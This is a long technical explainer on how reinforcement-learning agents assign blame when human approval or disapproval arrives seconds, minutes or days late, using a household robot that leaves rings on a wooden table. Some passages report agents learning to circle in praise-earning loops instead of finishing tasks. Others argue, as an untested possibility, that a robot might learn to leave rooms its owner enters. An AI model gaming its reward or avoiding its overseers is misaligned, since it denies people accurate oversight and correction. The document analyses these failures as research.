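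Knox and Stone attribute this to people praising more than they punish. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more praise than punishment in total, including people whose Tetris agents could barely clear a line. In an episodic task, reaching the goal ends the episode and the praise with it. If a loop earns more praise than punishment, a far-sighted agent does better to stay in it. With γ = 0.99 and an average reward of 0.5 per step, circling forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, and at γ = 1 its value is infinite. Even at γ = 0.99, a trainer whose key presses are worth 1 each will struggle to make the goal more attractive than the loop.

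A household robot could have the same problem. If its owner praises it for lifting a wet pot off the wood but says nothing when it puts the pot back, it can keep getting praise by repeating the two actions.

Knox and Stone first checked this with 19 models of approval that people had trained in Mountain Car. With γ = 1, all 19 led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. But those people had been training short-sighted agents and might have behaved differently with far-sighted ones. So Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER, in which TAMER learns to predict the person's signal R(s, a) while a second process, value iteration, keeps updating the value of every state:

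V(s) ← max_a [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the agent knew these probabilities in advance. The task was a maze with 30 squares, and the agent updated the values of all of them about 40 times between moves. A new signal could therefore affect values throughout the maze almost at once.

People trained VI-TAMER agents with five different discount factors, and success fell as the factor rose. Of the 42 trainers, 35 created at least one loop of behavior with positive total reward. Those training the most far-sighted agents gave mostly negative signals, and one complained that only the punishment key seemed to work.

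Removing the end of the episode solved the problem. In a second version, the agent returned to the start when it reached the goal and treated this as one more step, so reaching the goal no longer ended the praise. Agents with γ = 0.99 now had the highest rate of full success, though the differences among discount factors below 1 were not significant. The far-sighted agents had also learned about the goal itself. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower factors.

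This is encouraging for a household robot, whose work has no natural end. It also suggests a reason to avoid short episodes when feedback is mostly complaints, since a far-sighted agent that expects only punishment would do best to end the episode as soon as possible.

However, this success depended on a tiny world and a perfect model of it. In a larger world, an agent has to concentrate on states near its current one. When Knox and Stone imposed this restriction in the same maze, agents took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, instead of 93. This was probably because praise had raised the value of familiar squares, while distant ones still had their initial value of zero. The experiments also used signals about moves just made, so they did not test feedback that arrives 20 minutes later.

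### Marking the moments before a takeover

Researchers also train robot arms from human takeovers, as in the driving experiments described earlier. The simplest way to decide which actions made a takeover necessary is to blame every action in a fixed period before it. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues did this in Sirius, a system that trains a robot to imitate recorded actions (*Robot Learning on the Job*, 2022). Their operator took about 2 seconds to react, during which the robot took 15 actions, so they gave the 15 actions before each takeover a weight of zero. In two simulated tasks, the robot did worse when they treated those actions like any others. They tested each task with a single operator, who had to watch constantly.

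Sirius only excludes the marked actions from imitation. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) went further by labelling the 10 steps before a takeover as undesirable and training the robot's model to avoid them. Labelling mistakes therefore do more harm. When an action that didn't contribute to the takeover is marked, Sirius merely loses a training example, but this method teaches the robot to avoid that action.

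Both methods assume that the trouble started a fixed time before the person acted, which is doubtful. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in three tasks. On average, the robot's latest action was no worse just before a takeover than at other times, but takeovers followed a period in which the robot had stopped making progress or had lost ground. People also differ in how long they wait. A participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) left a robot stuck against a wall for 10 to 20 seconds, five to ten times as long as Sirius's stretch, because it sometimes freed itself.

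One response to uncertainty about when a mistake began is to leave the ambiguous period out of training. In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) trained a failure detector for a sandwich-making robot. They moved the start of the "bad" label to 1.5 seconds before the operator took over, and excluded the period from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the takeover from training for that label because nobody could say whether it was bad. With hand-made labels alone, the detector caught 35 per cent of mistakes before the operator reacted. Adding labels from takeovers raised this to 95 per cent. The test counted a takeover as the mistake, so it measures agreement with the operator. When they used the detector to weight the robot's training data, the robot completed 17 of 20 sandwiches instead of 14, a difference that could easily be chance.

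Other methods look for the point where things began to go wrong. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares what the robot sees with successful demonstrations. After a failure, such as tipping over a cup of marbles, it rewinds the robot to the last step at which the mismatch was at most a fifth of its current size, and a person restores the scene. How far it rewinds depends on how long the trouble lasted.

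Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, use a similar idea to correct a value function. If the operator takes over to rescue the robot and the task then succeeds, an ordinary value function passes the final reward back through the actions that made the rescue necessary. Their method, PACT, estimates task progress at each step, finds where progress slipped before the takeover, and lowers the values there, with the largest reductions at the end of the faulty stretch. Across five tasks on a real arm, average success rose from 58 to 82.5 per cent, though PACT also trains the robot directly on the operator's corrections. With the change, values in the faulty stretches went from slightly too high to too low.

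The wet pot example has this problem too. The kitchen ends up clean, so a robot rewarded for cleaning credits some of that reward to the earlier act of putting the pot on the table, and the owner's "bad" has to outweigh that credit.

Two groups deliberately prevent a human takeover from affecting the value of earlier states. Teegavarapu and colleagues give a bonus for the human's corrective actions, to encourage the robot to try them. With a single value function, the bonus would also raise the value of the mistakes that led to the takeover, so they keep it out of the estimate used to update earlier states. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, train a robot hand to predict whether the operator will take over at the next step, and to avoid actions that make this likely. They leave the prediction out of the value function because it reflects an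 operator's habits, which they do not want to influence the value of earlier states. As a result, the robot is warned of a takeover only one step ahead.

The more flexible methods could go back 20 minutes if the robot's task had been going badly for that long. They find the fault by detecting lost progress or a departure from successful demonstrations, and putting down a wet pot involves neither. The demonstrations may include it, if the person who recorded them did not know it could mark the wood. When the owner finds the ring, they have no reason to take over, because the robot is folding towels correctly.

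## What is learned when disapproval comes minutes after the action

The owner may still press "bad", since there is no other way to tell the robot about the ring. Suppose the robot uses the delay density that Warnell and colleagues chose for Bowling, which is uniform from 0.2 to 4 seconds. If it makes one decision a second, the credit window holds four decisions, and the robot was folding a towel during all four. The latest decision gets 21 per cent of the signal, and each of the three before it gets 26 per cent.

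For example, a robot could have a very simple model with one feature for each kind of action (1 while the robot is doing it, 0 otherwise). Each kind of action then has a single weight, which is its predicted approval. With a step size of 0.1 and no earlier training, the press lowers the prediction for folding towels from 0 to −0.1. The prediction for putting a wet pot on the table doesn't change, because that decision left the window almost 20 minutes before the press.

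That prediction may well be above zero. An owner who saw the robot clear the pot off the stove could have pressed "good" a second later, soon enough for the signal to reach that action. About a quarter of the credit would go to putting down the pot, and the later complaint would not reduce that share. If the owner praises the clearing every evening and later complains about a ring, the robot learns to put wet pots on the table and to stop folding towels.

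Misplaced blame is easier to repair than missing blame. If the owner praises the next folded towel, the prediction for folding rises from −0.1 to +0.01, which undoes the damage. The prediction for the pot gets no such correction, no matter how many rings the owner finds.

If nobody praises the folded towels, folding now ranks below sweeping, so the robot sweeps. The owner finds the next ring while the robot is sweeping, and sweeping drops in rank too. Knox and Stone relied on this kind of exploration, but here it only leads the robot from one harmless chore to another, and the robot never tries the metal rack.

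### Widening the window to half an hour

Lengthening the window to thirty minutes would include the pot with ten minutes to spare, and the 1,800 decisions in that window are easy to store. If the delay density is uniform over the window, each decision gets 1/1,800 of the signal.

Suppose the robot spent 600 of those decisions folding towels, 600 sweeping and 599 carrying laundry, and put down the pot once. The table shows how two of the four predictions change after a single "bad" and after a great many identical half-hours. The last two columns compare TAMER's summed error with Deep TAMER's separate errors.

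| Action | Decisions in the window | Change after one "bad" | Where it settles, summed error | Where it settles, separate errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 600 | −0.033 | −1.00 | −1 |
| Putting down the pot | 1 | −0.00006 | −0.002 | −1 |

Folding receives 600 times as much blame as the action that caused the ring. With the summed error, this ratio never improves, because once the three long chores together account for −1, no error is left to correct and the blame assigned to the pot stays near zero.

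With separate errors, the first change is the same, but each prediction keeps moving until it reaches the signal. The number of repetitions affects only how quickly it gets there. The prediction for folding is halfway to the signal after about 20 updates, and the prediction for the pot after about 12,500. Warnell and colleagues' agent made an extra update from its stored signals every 10 steps. At that rate, and at one decision a second, the robot would make 12,500 updates in about a day and a half, if each one replayed a whole half-hour.

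Weighting each action's own error removes the 600-fold imbalance, but it also removes every other difference between the actions, because the robot now predicts −1 for everything it did in that half-hour.

The summed error's one theoretical advantage is that it fits all the weights together. If half-hours with a pot keep ending in "bad" and similar half-hours without one don't, the pot's weight is the one that has to change. But the pot makes up only 1/1,800 of the total, so its weight would have to reach about −1,800 to explain a signal of −1. With a step size of 0.1 and every other weight already correct, moving the pot's weight halfway there would take about 22 million updates.

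A designer could remove the imbalance more simply by counting each kind of action once per window, however often the robot repeated it. The pot would then get the same share of the blame as folding towels. This is fairer, but it still doesn't identify the pot as a more likely cause than the towels.

A wide window also weakens prompt signals. If the owner sees the robot put down a dripping pot and presses "bad" a second later, a uniform half-hour window spreads that press over 1,800 decisions too. A compromise would put 90 per cent of the density in the first 4 seconds and spread the rest across the half-hour. Prompt signals would then mostly reach the right action, but when a signal came late, the responsible action would get only a tenth of the already tiny share it gets under the uniform window.

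### When repetition helps

Comparing many half-hours can single out the pot. With separate errors, the prediction for an action settles at the average of the signals that followed it, weighted by credit. Suppose the owner has given 100 signals, 20 "bad" and 80 "good", each covering the half-hour before it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that none of the half-hours overlap and that an action counts once in each half-hour that includes it.

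| Action | Half-hours before "bad" (of 20) | Half-hours before "good" (of 80) | Average signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 10 | 40 | +0.60 |
| Putting a wet pot on the table | 18 | 4 | −0.64 |
| Putting a wet pot on the rack | 1 | 4 | +0.60 |
| Clearing newspapers off the table to make room for the pot | 18 | 4 | −0.64 |
| Descaling the kettle | 1 | 0 | −1.00 |

Folding towels came before half the complaints and half the praise, so its average signal is (40 − 10)/50 = 0.6, the same as the average of all 100 signals. Folding towels twice as often wouldn't change its average, as long as it came before the same share of the praise as of the complaints. Leaving the pot on the table averages (4 − 18)/22 = −0.64, while putting it on the rack averages +0.6, so the robot will use the rack.

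In general, the average signal for an action a is

1 − 2 P(bad | a), where P(bad | a) = P(bad) × P(a | bad) / P(a)

P(a | bad) is the share of complaints that had the action in the half-hour before them, and P(a) is the share of all half-hours that included it. The average falls below that of all signals only if P(a | bad) is greater than P(a | good), meaning that the responsible action is more common before complaints than before praise. Here the two figures are 0.9 and 0.05.

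This comparison still works with quite a lot of noise. If the owner had found half of the 18 rings too late for the window, the pot would still have 9 complaints against 4 pieces of praise, an average of −0.38, and the robot would still choose the rack. But the responsible action has to be inside the window at least some of the time, so repetition doesn't help a robot with a 4-second window.

TAMER also needs praise to compare with complaints. It makes no update when the owner says nothing, so if the owner only complains, it has no examples of half-hours that went well, and its estimate for every action settles at −1. Counting silence as mild approval would supply those examples, but that assumption backfired in the driving experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

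Too much praise also causes trouble, because wide windows overlap in practice. Suppose the owner praises three folded towels in the 20 minutes between the pot and the discovery of the ring. The windows for all three signals also include the pot, even though the owner was praising only the towels. The pot now has three "goods" and one "bad", an average of +0.5.

The example above works only because the robot sometimes used the rack. If it had put a wet pot on the table in every half-hour, the pot would have been equally common before praise and complaints, and its average would have been +0.6, like everything else. A TAMER agent that always takes the top-ranked action is prone to this problem because it does the same thing each time the same situation comes up.

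The comparison cannot distinguish between actions that always occur together, even when the behaviour around them varies. The robot clears newspapers off the table every time it is about to put a pot there, and at no other time. Clearing the newspapers is harmless, but the two actions have identical records. If the robot happens to leave the newspapers in place and puts the pot beside them, the owner will find more rings and the records will then differ, but the table will have been damaged further.

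*KPHarness* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in a system for game-playing agents. If a game ends in success, the system gives each choice a bonus, which is smaller for choices further from the end. According to the paper, this credit shows which choices are associated with success but doesn't identify what any individual choice contributed.

Rare actions are even harder to judge. The robot has descaled the kettle once, and the owner happened to find a ring within half an hour, so descaling has the worst record in the table. Suppose the robot has done each of 30 harmless kinds of action only once. Since 20 per cent of signals are complaints, about 6 of the 30 will have been followed by a complaint by chance. A damaging action that the robot has also done once will have the same record as those 6.

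After each action has occurred three times, the expected number of harmless actions that drew a complaint every time by chance is only 30 × 0.2³ = 0.24, so a harmful action would probably stand out. But the damage has to happen three times, and the owner has to notice it within the window each time. That may be acceptable for marks on a table, but not for a side effect that ruins a floor or injures someone.

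### What the moment of discovery teaches

A robot can learn little about the pot from a late signal, but it can learn something about the circumstances in which the owner found the ring. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* describes the moment when a person steps in as a threshold on their tolerance for error, which a robot can learn from. That makes sense if the person has been watching the robot get gradually worse. But if the owner walks into the kitchen and finds a ring, the timing of their disapproval mostly reflects when they came in.

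Suppose the robot is folding towels in the kitchen this time, and its state includes a feature for whether the owner is in the room. The narrow-window update lowers the weights for both folding towels and the owner's presence. The robot may be sweeping when the next signal comes, so the blame is spread across different chores, but the weight for the owner's presence falls every time. Since signals come only when somebody is there to give them, the robot's predictions about being alone stay at zero.

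If complaints outnumber praise, the robot learns to expect low approval whenever the owner is in the room. This prediction is correct. The robot's response to it depends on how it chooses actions.

A plain TAMER agent that learns a penalty for the owner's presence may not act on it. The agent compares the actions available in its current state, and the penalty lowers all of their predicted values equally, so their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the features describe what an action leads to, as in Knox and Stone's Tetris agent, which represented each placement by the difference between the board before and after it. A household robot built the same way would represent leaving the kitchen as a change from "owner present" to "owner absent". If complaints tend to come just after the owner walks in, the robot learns a negative weight for the change from absent to present, and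 so predicts positive feedback for leaving.

A far-sighted agent has a stronger reason to leave because it adds up discounted future approval, as the version of TAMER in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* does. Suppose the robot expects −0.05 for each second with the owner and 0 when alone. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth −0.05/(1 − 0.99) = −5 and leaving is worth 0. The robot would work in empty rooms and move on when the owner came in.

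Avoiding the owner would make the original problem worse. An owner who sees less of the robot finds its side effects later, so more complaints come late, and these further lower the value the robot places on being near the owner. The robot would keep putting wet pots on the table. The owner might think it feels guilty or is hiding the evidence, although it has learned no connection between the pot and the ring on the table.

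This argument is based on how the methods update their predictions, and no published experiment appears to have tested it. It also assumes that complaints outnumber praise. People who train agents usually praise more than they punish, and a robot that hears mostly praise would learn to seek its owner out. But trainers tend to praise less as the agent improves, while the rings continue, so complaints could come to outnumber praise over months of use.

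### Experiments with longer delays

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have given an agent a person's approval signals several minutes late. *DQN-TAMER* simulated delays of at most two steps, and recent methods such as *Pref-GUIDE* still start from real-time human ratings. The dilution and base-rate results above are arithmetic, so they hold wherever their assumptions do, but it is unknown how badly a real robot with a real owner would behave.

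The best controlled comparison of short and long delays comes from Zhu and colleagues, who varied the delay of takeovers for a simulated humanoid. They used a program as the expert because controlling a humanoid is too difficult for a person. They trained the same method on three equal-sized sets of corrections, and the agents scored an average of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays, and 3,343 with long delays. These agents learned only by imitating the expert, so the result shows that late corrections teach less, but not that blame goes to the wrong action.

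The closest experiment to one on delayed human disapproval used no human feedback. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write programs for simulated robots and revise them after seeing reports of what went wrong. In one task, hanging up a wrench, the robot misjudged the position of the wrench's ring early on, but the failure only became visible at the end, when the robot reached for the wrong place.

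When the report covered only the attempt as a whole, the agent repeatedly rewrote the final reaching movement, and the robot succeeded in 7 per cent of test cases. When the report gave the result of each meaningful step, such as locating the ring, success rose to 90 per cent. A report on every movement gave 45 per cent, because it left out steps that involved no movement. Across five tasks, average success was 25 per cent with whole-attempt reports, 36 per cent with reports on each movement and 52 per cent with reports on each step. But whole-attempt reports did best at packing syringes, with 90 per cent success against 50 per cent for reports on each step.

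The coding agent made the same mistake as in the towel example, though it is a much more capable learner. It could read the program and reason about what caused what, but it still blamed whatever the robot was doing when the failure appeared. Chen and colleagues' remedy works because the early error was already detectable when it happened. Reports on each of the household robot's steps would not reveal its error, because they would show a pot on a table that had no mark yet.

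People can lose track of what a signal refers to when it comes a few seconds late. *WSCoach* (2025) describes a wearable device that plays a short sound when its wearer says a word they are trying to avoid. In a pilot test with delays from 0.5 to 5 seconds, participants were confused about which word the sound was for when the delay was longer than 2 seconds. They knew what they had just said and what kind of mistake to look for, so they had more information than a TAMER agent has.

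Late disapproval occurs in ordinary use. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected real sessions in which people working with AI coding agents objected to a decision the agent had made earlier. After two rounds of review, human annotators agreed on the decision and the evidence for it in 93 of 100 sessions. But the researchers selected sessions in which the objection could be linked to a decision, and the users objected in words. The study tests whether a monitor can spot such decisions before the user objects, so no agent learned from the complaints.

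### Whether trainers would adapt

One might object that a sensible owner, unlike the one in the example, would not press the button, because they can see that the robot is folding towels properly. People do seem to know when they are late. Zhu and colleagues say that experts generally know in hindsight how long they delayed.

Withholding the signal protects the towels and keeps the robot from associating the owner's presence with complaints. But the prediction for the pot doesn't change, and any praise it received still counts, so the robot keeps making rings. If owners report only the damage they catch at once, the robot learns nothing about the damage they notice later.

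People also probably would not withhold signals reliably. An owner would need to know roughly how far back in time a press applies, and Knox and Stone told their trainers nothing about how the agent learned. The Bowling trainers still gave their signals after waiting for the pins to fall. Zhu and colleagues' experts sometimes reacted too late, and sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover by itself.

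*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* overlooks the problem of delayed disapproval. The review lists negative side effects among the problems that human input can relieve, and gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over furniture. It says separately that feedback poses less of a credit assignment problem than a delayed reward because people can often respond shortly after the behaviour. Both points hold for falling furniture. But when a side effect appears slowly, people can't respond soon after the action that caused it, so their feedback loses the advantage in credit assignment that it needs to relieve the problem.

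An owner might try to help by calling the robot over to the table, pointing at the ring and pressing "bad". With a 4-second window, the blame then falls on coming when called and standing by the table. The owner would do better to wait until the robot next picks up a wet pot and press the button as it lowers the pot towards the wood, so that the signal is prompt. But this requires the owner to remember the complaint, be in the kitchen at the right moment, and know what caused the ring.

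People sometimes blame the wrong decision for a delayed bad result. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval game in which they divided aircraft between attack and defence once a minute, with advice from two AI systems. A game lasted up to seven minutes and ended with a score. The timing of the defence mattered most, and holding aircraft back and sending them out gradually tended to score highest. But after a bad game, players often kept the same defence and delayed their attack, which made comparatively little difference.

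In this experiment the delays did reach minutes, but the learners were people and the feedback was a game score. No group received immediate feedback, so the delay may not have caused the mistakes. The defensive adviser's recommendation to send aircraft out early and all together could have misled players even without a delay. Still, the players had made every decision themselves only minutes earlier, whereas the owner of the table didn't see the pot go down, and a glass or a vase could have left the same ring.

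## Disapproval that comes episodes later

Now suppose the wooden table is in a dining room the owner enters only every few days. Each day's housework is one episode, and the robot puts a wet pot on the table every evening. On Friday the owner finds a ring that dates from Monday. By then the robot has repeated the action several times, other feedback may have changed its policy, and it may have no record of Monday's episode.

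A record of the robot's decisions would take little storage. At one decision a second, an eight-hour day contains 28,800 decisions, and a month contains fewer than a million. But the methods described so far don't keep such a record. TAMER deletes actions that have left its credit window. An eligibility trace with a fading factor of 0.9999 would give Monday's pot a weight of about 0.00001 after four working days, even if the robot carried the trace over from one episode to the next. The last state of an episode has a value of zero by definition, so a value function can't pass blame back to an earlier episode, and Friday's complaint can lower the value only of what happened on Friday.

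So the robot needs a list of earlier actions that a complaint could still be about. In *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays*, Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2025) studied learners that can track only a limited number of past decisions at once. They found that a short list can be enough if the learner knows each delay in advance or can drop one decision to make room for another. *Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2026) removes the need to know delays in advance. Its learner chooses at random which decisions to track and gives the feedback it receives extra weight to make up for what it misses. In the best case, the list needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. For ten years of daily episodes, that logarithm is about 8.

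Random tracking suits frequent, minor feedback better than rare damage. If a robot keeps a record of one day in ten, chosen at random, it can count each complaint about a recorded day ten times, and its averages will be right in the long run. But it will learn nothing from nine in ten cases of rare damage, because they will happen on days it didn't record.

### How long silence has to last

By Tuesday morning, nobody has complained about Monday's pot. TAMER would ignore this silence. Counting it as approval instead backfired in the driving experiments. When complaints take days to arrive, silence the next morning is very weak evidence of approval.

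Advertisers have the same problem. They want to know what share of the people who click on an advertisement will go on to buy something, but the purchase can come up to a month later. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), Chapelle dealt with this by modelling separately whether a purchase will ever come and how long it takes. For complaints, let p be the chance that an action ever draws one, and m the mean delay. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, the chance that a complaint has arrived by time e after the action is

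p(1 − exp(−e/m))

Suppose 60 per cent of wet pots eventually draw a complaint, after four days on average.

| Days since the pot | Share of eventual complaints that have arrived | Chance that this pot has drawn a complaint | Chance that one is still to come, after silence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 13% | 54% |
| 4 | 63% | 38% | 36% |
| 12 | 95% | 57% | 7% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 60% | 0.1% |

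After a day of silence, a complaint is still more likely than not.

Counting silence as approval also makes the robot favour its newest choices. Suppose the robot has put pots on the metal rack for months, and 20 per cent of them drew complaints because they dripped on the floor. The robot then tries the table for a day. A day later, only about 13 per cent of the pots on the table have drawn a complaint, so the table looks safer than the rack, although its eventual complaint rate is three times as high. When the remaining complaints arrive, the robot may well switch to another option that nobody has had time to complain about.

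Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out how to estimate p and m together from a log of past cases. A complaint that arrived after a delay d contributes

(p/m) exp(−d/m)

to the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole log. A silence that has lasted for time e contributes

1 − p + p exp(−e/m)

The learner looks for the values of p and m that make the log most probable. In the advertising model, both depend on features of the click. For a robot, they could depend on features of the state and action.

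The formula for silence shows how the model improves on both simple rules. When e is 0, the formula equals 1 whatever p is, so a fresh silence doesn't change the estimate, as in TAMER. As e grows, the value approaches 1 − p, and the silence counts fully as evidence that the action will draw no complaint. Statisticians call such a silence a censored observation, because the robot knows only that any complaint must take longer than e to arrive.

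Correcting for missing complaints makes the estimate noisier. Suppose the robot put down ten pots a day ago and knows m. Its best estimate of p is the share of pots that have drawn a complaint so far, divided by 0.22. One complaint gives an estimate of 0.45, two give 0.90, and three give 1.36, which the robot has to cap at 1.

The correction also depends on the shape of the delay distribution. In a large advertising dataset, *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) found that over 58.7 per cent of purchases came on the first day and the rest were spread evenly over a long period. An exponential curve matched to the first day would put 99.8 per cent of purchases within the first week. If the rest were spread evenly over the remainder of a 30-day period, the actual figure would be about 67 per cent.

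Customers' reaction times to the coffee robot's errors had a standard deviation nearly twice their mean, whereas an exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean. Delays in complaints about side effects may vary similarly, since an owner may see a ring mark the same day or not until they next move the furniture. Safari and colleagues also adapt their method to the Weibull distribution, which can have a longer tail than the exponential.

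A designer could avoid modelling the delay by waiting until silence is nearly conclusive, which takes 12 days in the example. But the robot would leave 12 more pots on the table before it learned anything from the first. Using complaints immediately and waiting only when there are none would bias the data, because every recent action in it would be one that drew a complaint.

*Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes another approach, which records each click as a failure immediately and adds a second record if a purchase follows. In the same way, 100 wet pots would produce 100 records of silence and eventually 60 of complaints. Complaints make up 38 per cent of the 160 records, which is too low, but dividing the 60 complaints by the 100 records of silence gives the correct rate of 60 per cent.

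All these methods require data on which click led to each purchase. Similarly, the robot can work out the delay d only if it can tell which pot a complaint is about. The advertising model therefore helps with attributed feedback, which identifies the action it concerns. Pressing the "bad" button alone gives anonymous feedback, which the robot would have to trace to an action before it could use the model.

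### When the policy has changed

A change of policy between Monday and Friday has little effect on TAMER, which predicts approval for an action regardless of how often the robot now takes it. People's judgements can still shift with the robot's recent behaviour, as the experiments behind COACH found. The policy change affects methods that adjust action probabilities directly, such as COACH, more than it affects TAMER, because their updates are correct on average only for actions chosen by the current policy.

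The standard correction is an importance weight, the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the robot took it. Suppose the robot chose the table with probability 0.8 and the rack with probability 0.2 on Monday, and these probabilities have swapped by Friday. A complaint on Friday about Monday's pot on the table gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the robot had used the rack on Monday, a late signal about that would get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weights average 1 under Monday's policy, since 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.

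Large weights make learning erratic, because one late signal about a formerly rare action can outweigh many others. Designers therefore often clip the weights at a maximum. With a maximum of 1, the average weight in this example falls to 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, so the robot learns too little from late signals overall.

Raj (2026), in *Retroactive Advantage Correction*, applies clipped weights to late scores in the training of language models. Some scores take longer than others, for example when a program has to run the model's code or a person has to review a difficult case. By then the model may have gone through several more updates. Ordinary training would use a quick, rough score and ignore the late one. Raj's method, RAC, keeps a queue of outputs that are waiting for a late score. When one arrives, it computes

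correction = age weight × importance weight × (late score − quick score)

and adds this to the advantage estimates used in the next update. It doesn't revise earlier updates. The age weight falls slowly, so a score that comes 25 updates late keeps about 98 per cent of its effect.

Raj proves that the corrections add up, on average, to the full difference between the late and quick scores, under three conditions:

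- The importance weight averages 1 for each action in each state.
- For a given state and action, the weight is independent of the difference between the two scores.
- None of the late signal is lost, either because a score never arrives or because the age weight shrinks it.

If 15 per cent of the signal is lost, the total correction is 15 per cent too small. The exact result requires the importance weights to average 1. Because RAC clips them at 1 by default, they can average 1 only if they all equal 1, so the result holds only while the policy stays the same. Raj acknowledges that the condition is only approximately true when the policy drifts.

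In a toy problem with three states and two actions, where scores came 25 updates late on average, RAC reduced the error in the policy by a factor of 47.9. Waiting for every late score reduced it by a factor of 27.1 and took 26 times as long as ordinary training. But Raj kept the policy fixed when correcting for late scores, so every importance weight was 1 and the test didn't show whether RAC works when the policy has changed. RAC also helped less in larger problems. Across several randomly generated problems of each size, it reduced the error by an average factor of 17.9 with three states and two actions, and 4.65 with 20 states and eight actions.

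Raj also tried RAC on 500 responses from a fixed language model. When every score came five steps late, the error in the advantage estimates was 1.38 times smaller than without the late scores. When the delays varied at random, the error barely fell, although the estimates pointed in a direction closer to the correct one. In this test, Raj added each correction to the estimate for whichever response was current when the late score arrived, which probably explains the weak result. He has not yet tested RAC in a full training run of a language model.

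RAC can match each late score to its output, so it can look up that output's quick score and original probability. But the household robot can't calculate an importance weight for Friday's complaint unless it has identified which action the complaint is about.

### What delay costs in theory

Theorists measure the effect of delay by regret, the reward a learner misses by not making the best fixed choice every time. The simplest setting is a bandit problem, in which the learner picks one of K options in each of T rounds and no round affects the next. The robot's choice each evening between the table, the rack and a folded newspaper is roughly a bandit problem.

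Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, analysed attributed feedback, in which each late signal carries the time of the decision it concerns. If the results of each option follow a fixed distribution, then

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δ_i G_i

Here Δ_i is how much worse option i is on average than the best option, and G_i is the expected maximum number of signals about option i outstanding at once.

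Delay increases regret only by an added term here because the learner can store feedback by option. Joulani and colleagues keep a separate queue of signals for each option and run an ordinary learning algorithm on the queues. When the algorithm picks an option, it takes the next signal from that option's queue. If the queue is empty, the learner keeps choosing that option until a signal arrives. The delay leads to some extra tries, but the algorithm learns as if feedback were immediate. The owner wouldn't need to say which evening's pot left the ring, as long as the robot knew the complaint was about wet pots on the table.

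With one pot a day and a mean delay of four days, about four signals are outstanding on a typical day. Joulani and colleagues' bound on the expected maximum number outstanding over 1,000 days is about 29, and it grows slowly over longer periods. Most of the damage is a batch of rings near the start.

Delay adds more regret if the results can change arbitrarily over time, for instance because the owner keeps replacing the furniture. If regret without delay grows with √T, Joulani and colleagues' bound for this case is √(G + 1) times as large when at most G signals are outstanding, or about 2.2 times as large for G = 4. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) describes the same contrast in more recent results. With fixed distributions, the regret added by delay depends on how many observations are missing and not on T, while with arbitrary losses it grows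 with T.

Delay also causes greater losses when options share features, as they do in TAMER's original weighted sum. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) proves that, with n features, the unavoidable loss from delay grows with √n times the longest mean delay of any option. With 100 features, that is ten times the longest mean delay.

*Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that sees only the sum of the rewards arriving in each round, not which decisions produced them. It finds that this adds surprisingly little regret if the learner knows the average delay. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2021) considers losses that can follow any pattern and can each be spread over several rounds. The table gives the regret in each case, omitting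 constant factors and, in the second row, logarithms. The mean delay is μ and the maximum is d.

| Results of each option | Attributed feedback | Anonymous feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distribution | √(KT log T) + Kμ | √(KT log K) + Kμ |
| Any sequence | √((d + K)T) | √((d + 1)KT) |

In the first row, anonymity makes almost no difference, although the anonymous result also requires the delay to have a known limit that isn't too large. In the second row, with ten options and delays of up to 30 days, anonymity makes the regret about 2.8 times as large.

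These results don't help a robot that goes about its normal work and receives an anonymous complaint. Pike-Burke and colleagues say that credit assignment would be "hopeless" for a passive learner without further information. Their algorithm solves the problem by choosing the same option many times in a row. If the robot puts every wet pot on the table for 40 days and the mean delay is four days, most of the complaints in that period will be about the table. Complaints left over from earlier choices, and those that arrive too late to count, change the expected average by at most 4/40 = 0.1 per day. The robot then does the same with the rack, compares the averages, drops any option that is clearly worse, and continues with longer runs.

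Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also repeat each choice in blocks of at least 2d + 1 rounds. They use only the last d + 1 rounds, when no feedback from earlier choices remains. If d is 30 days, a block lasts at least 61 days, and the agent could leave a wet pot on the table on each of them.

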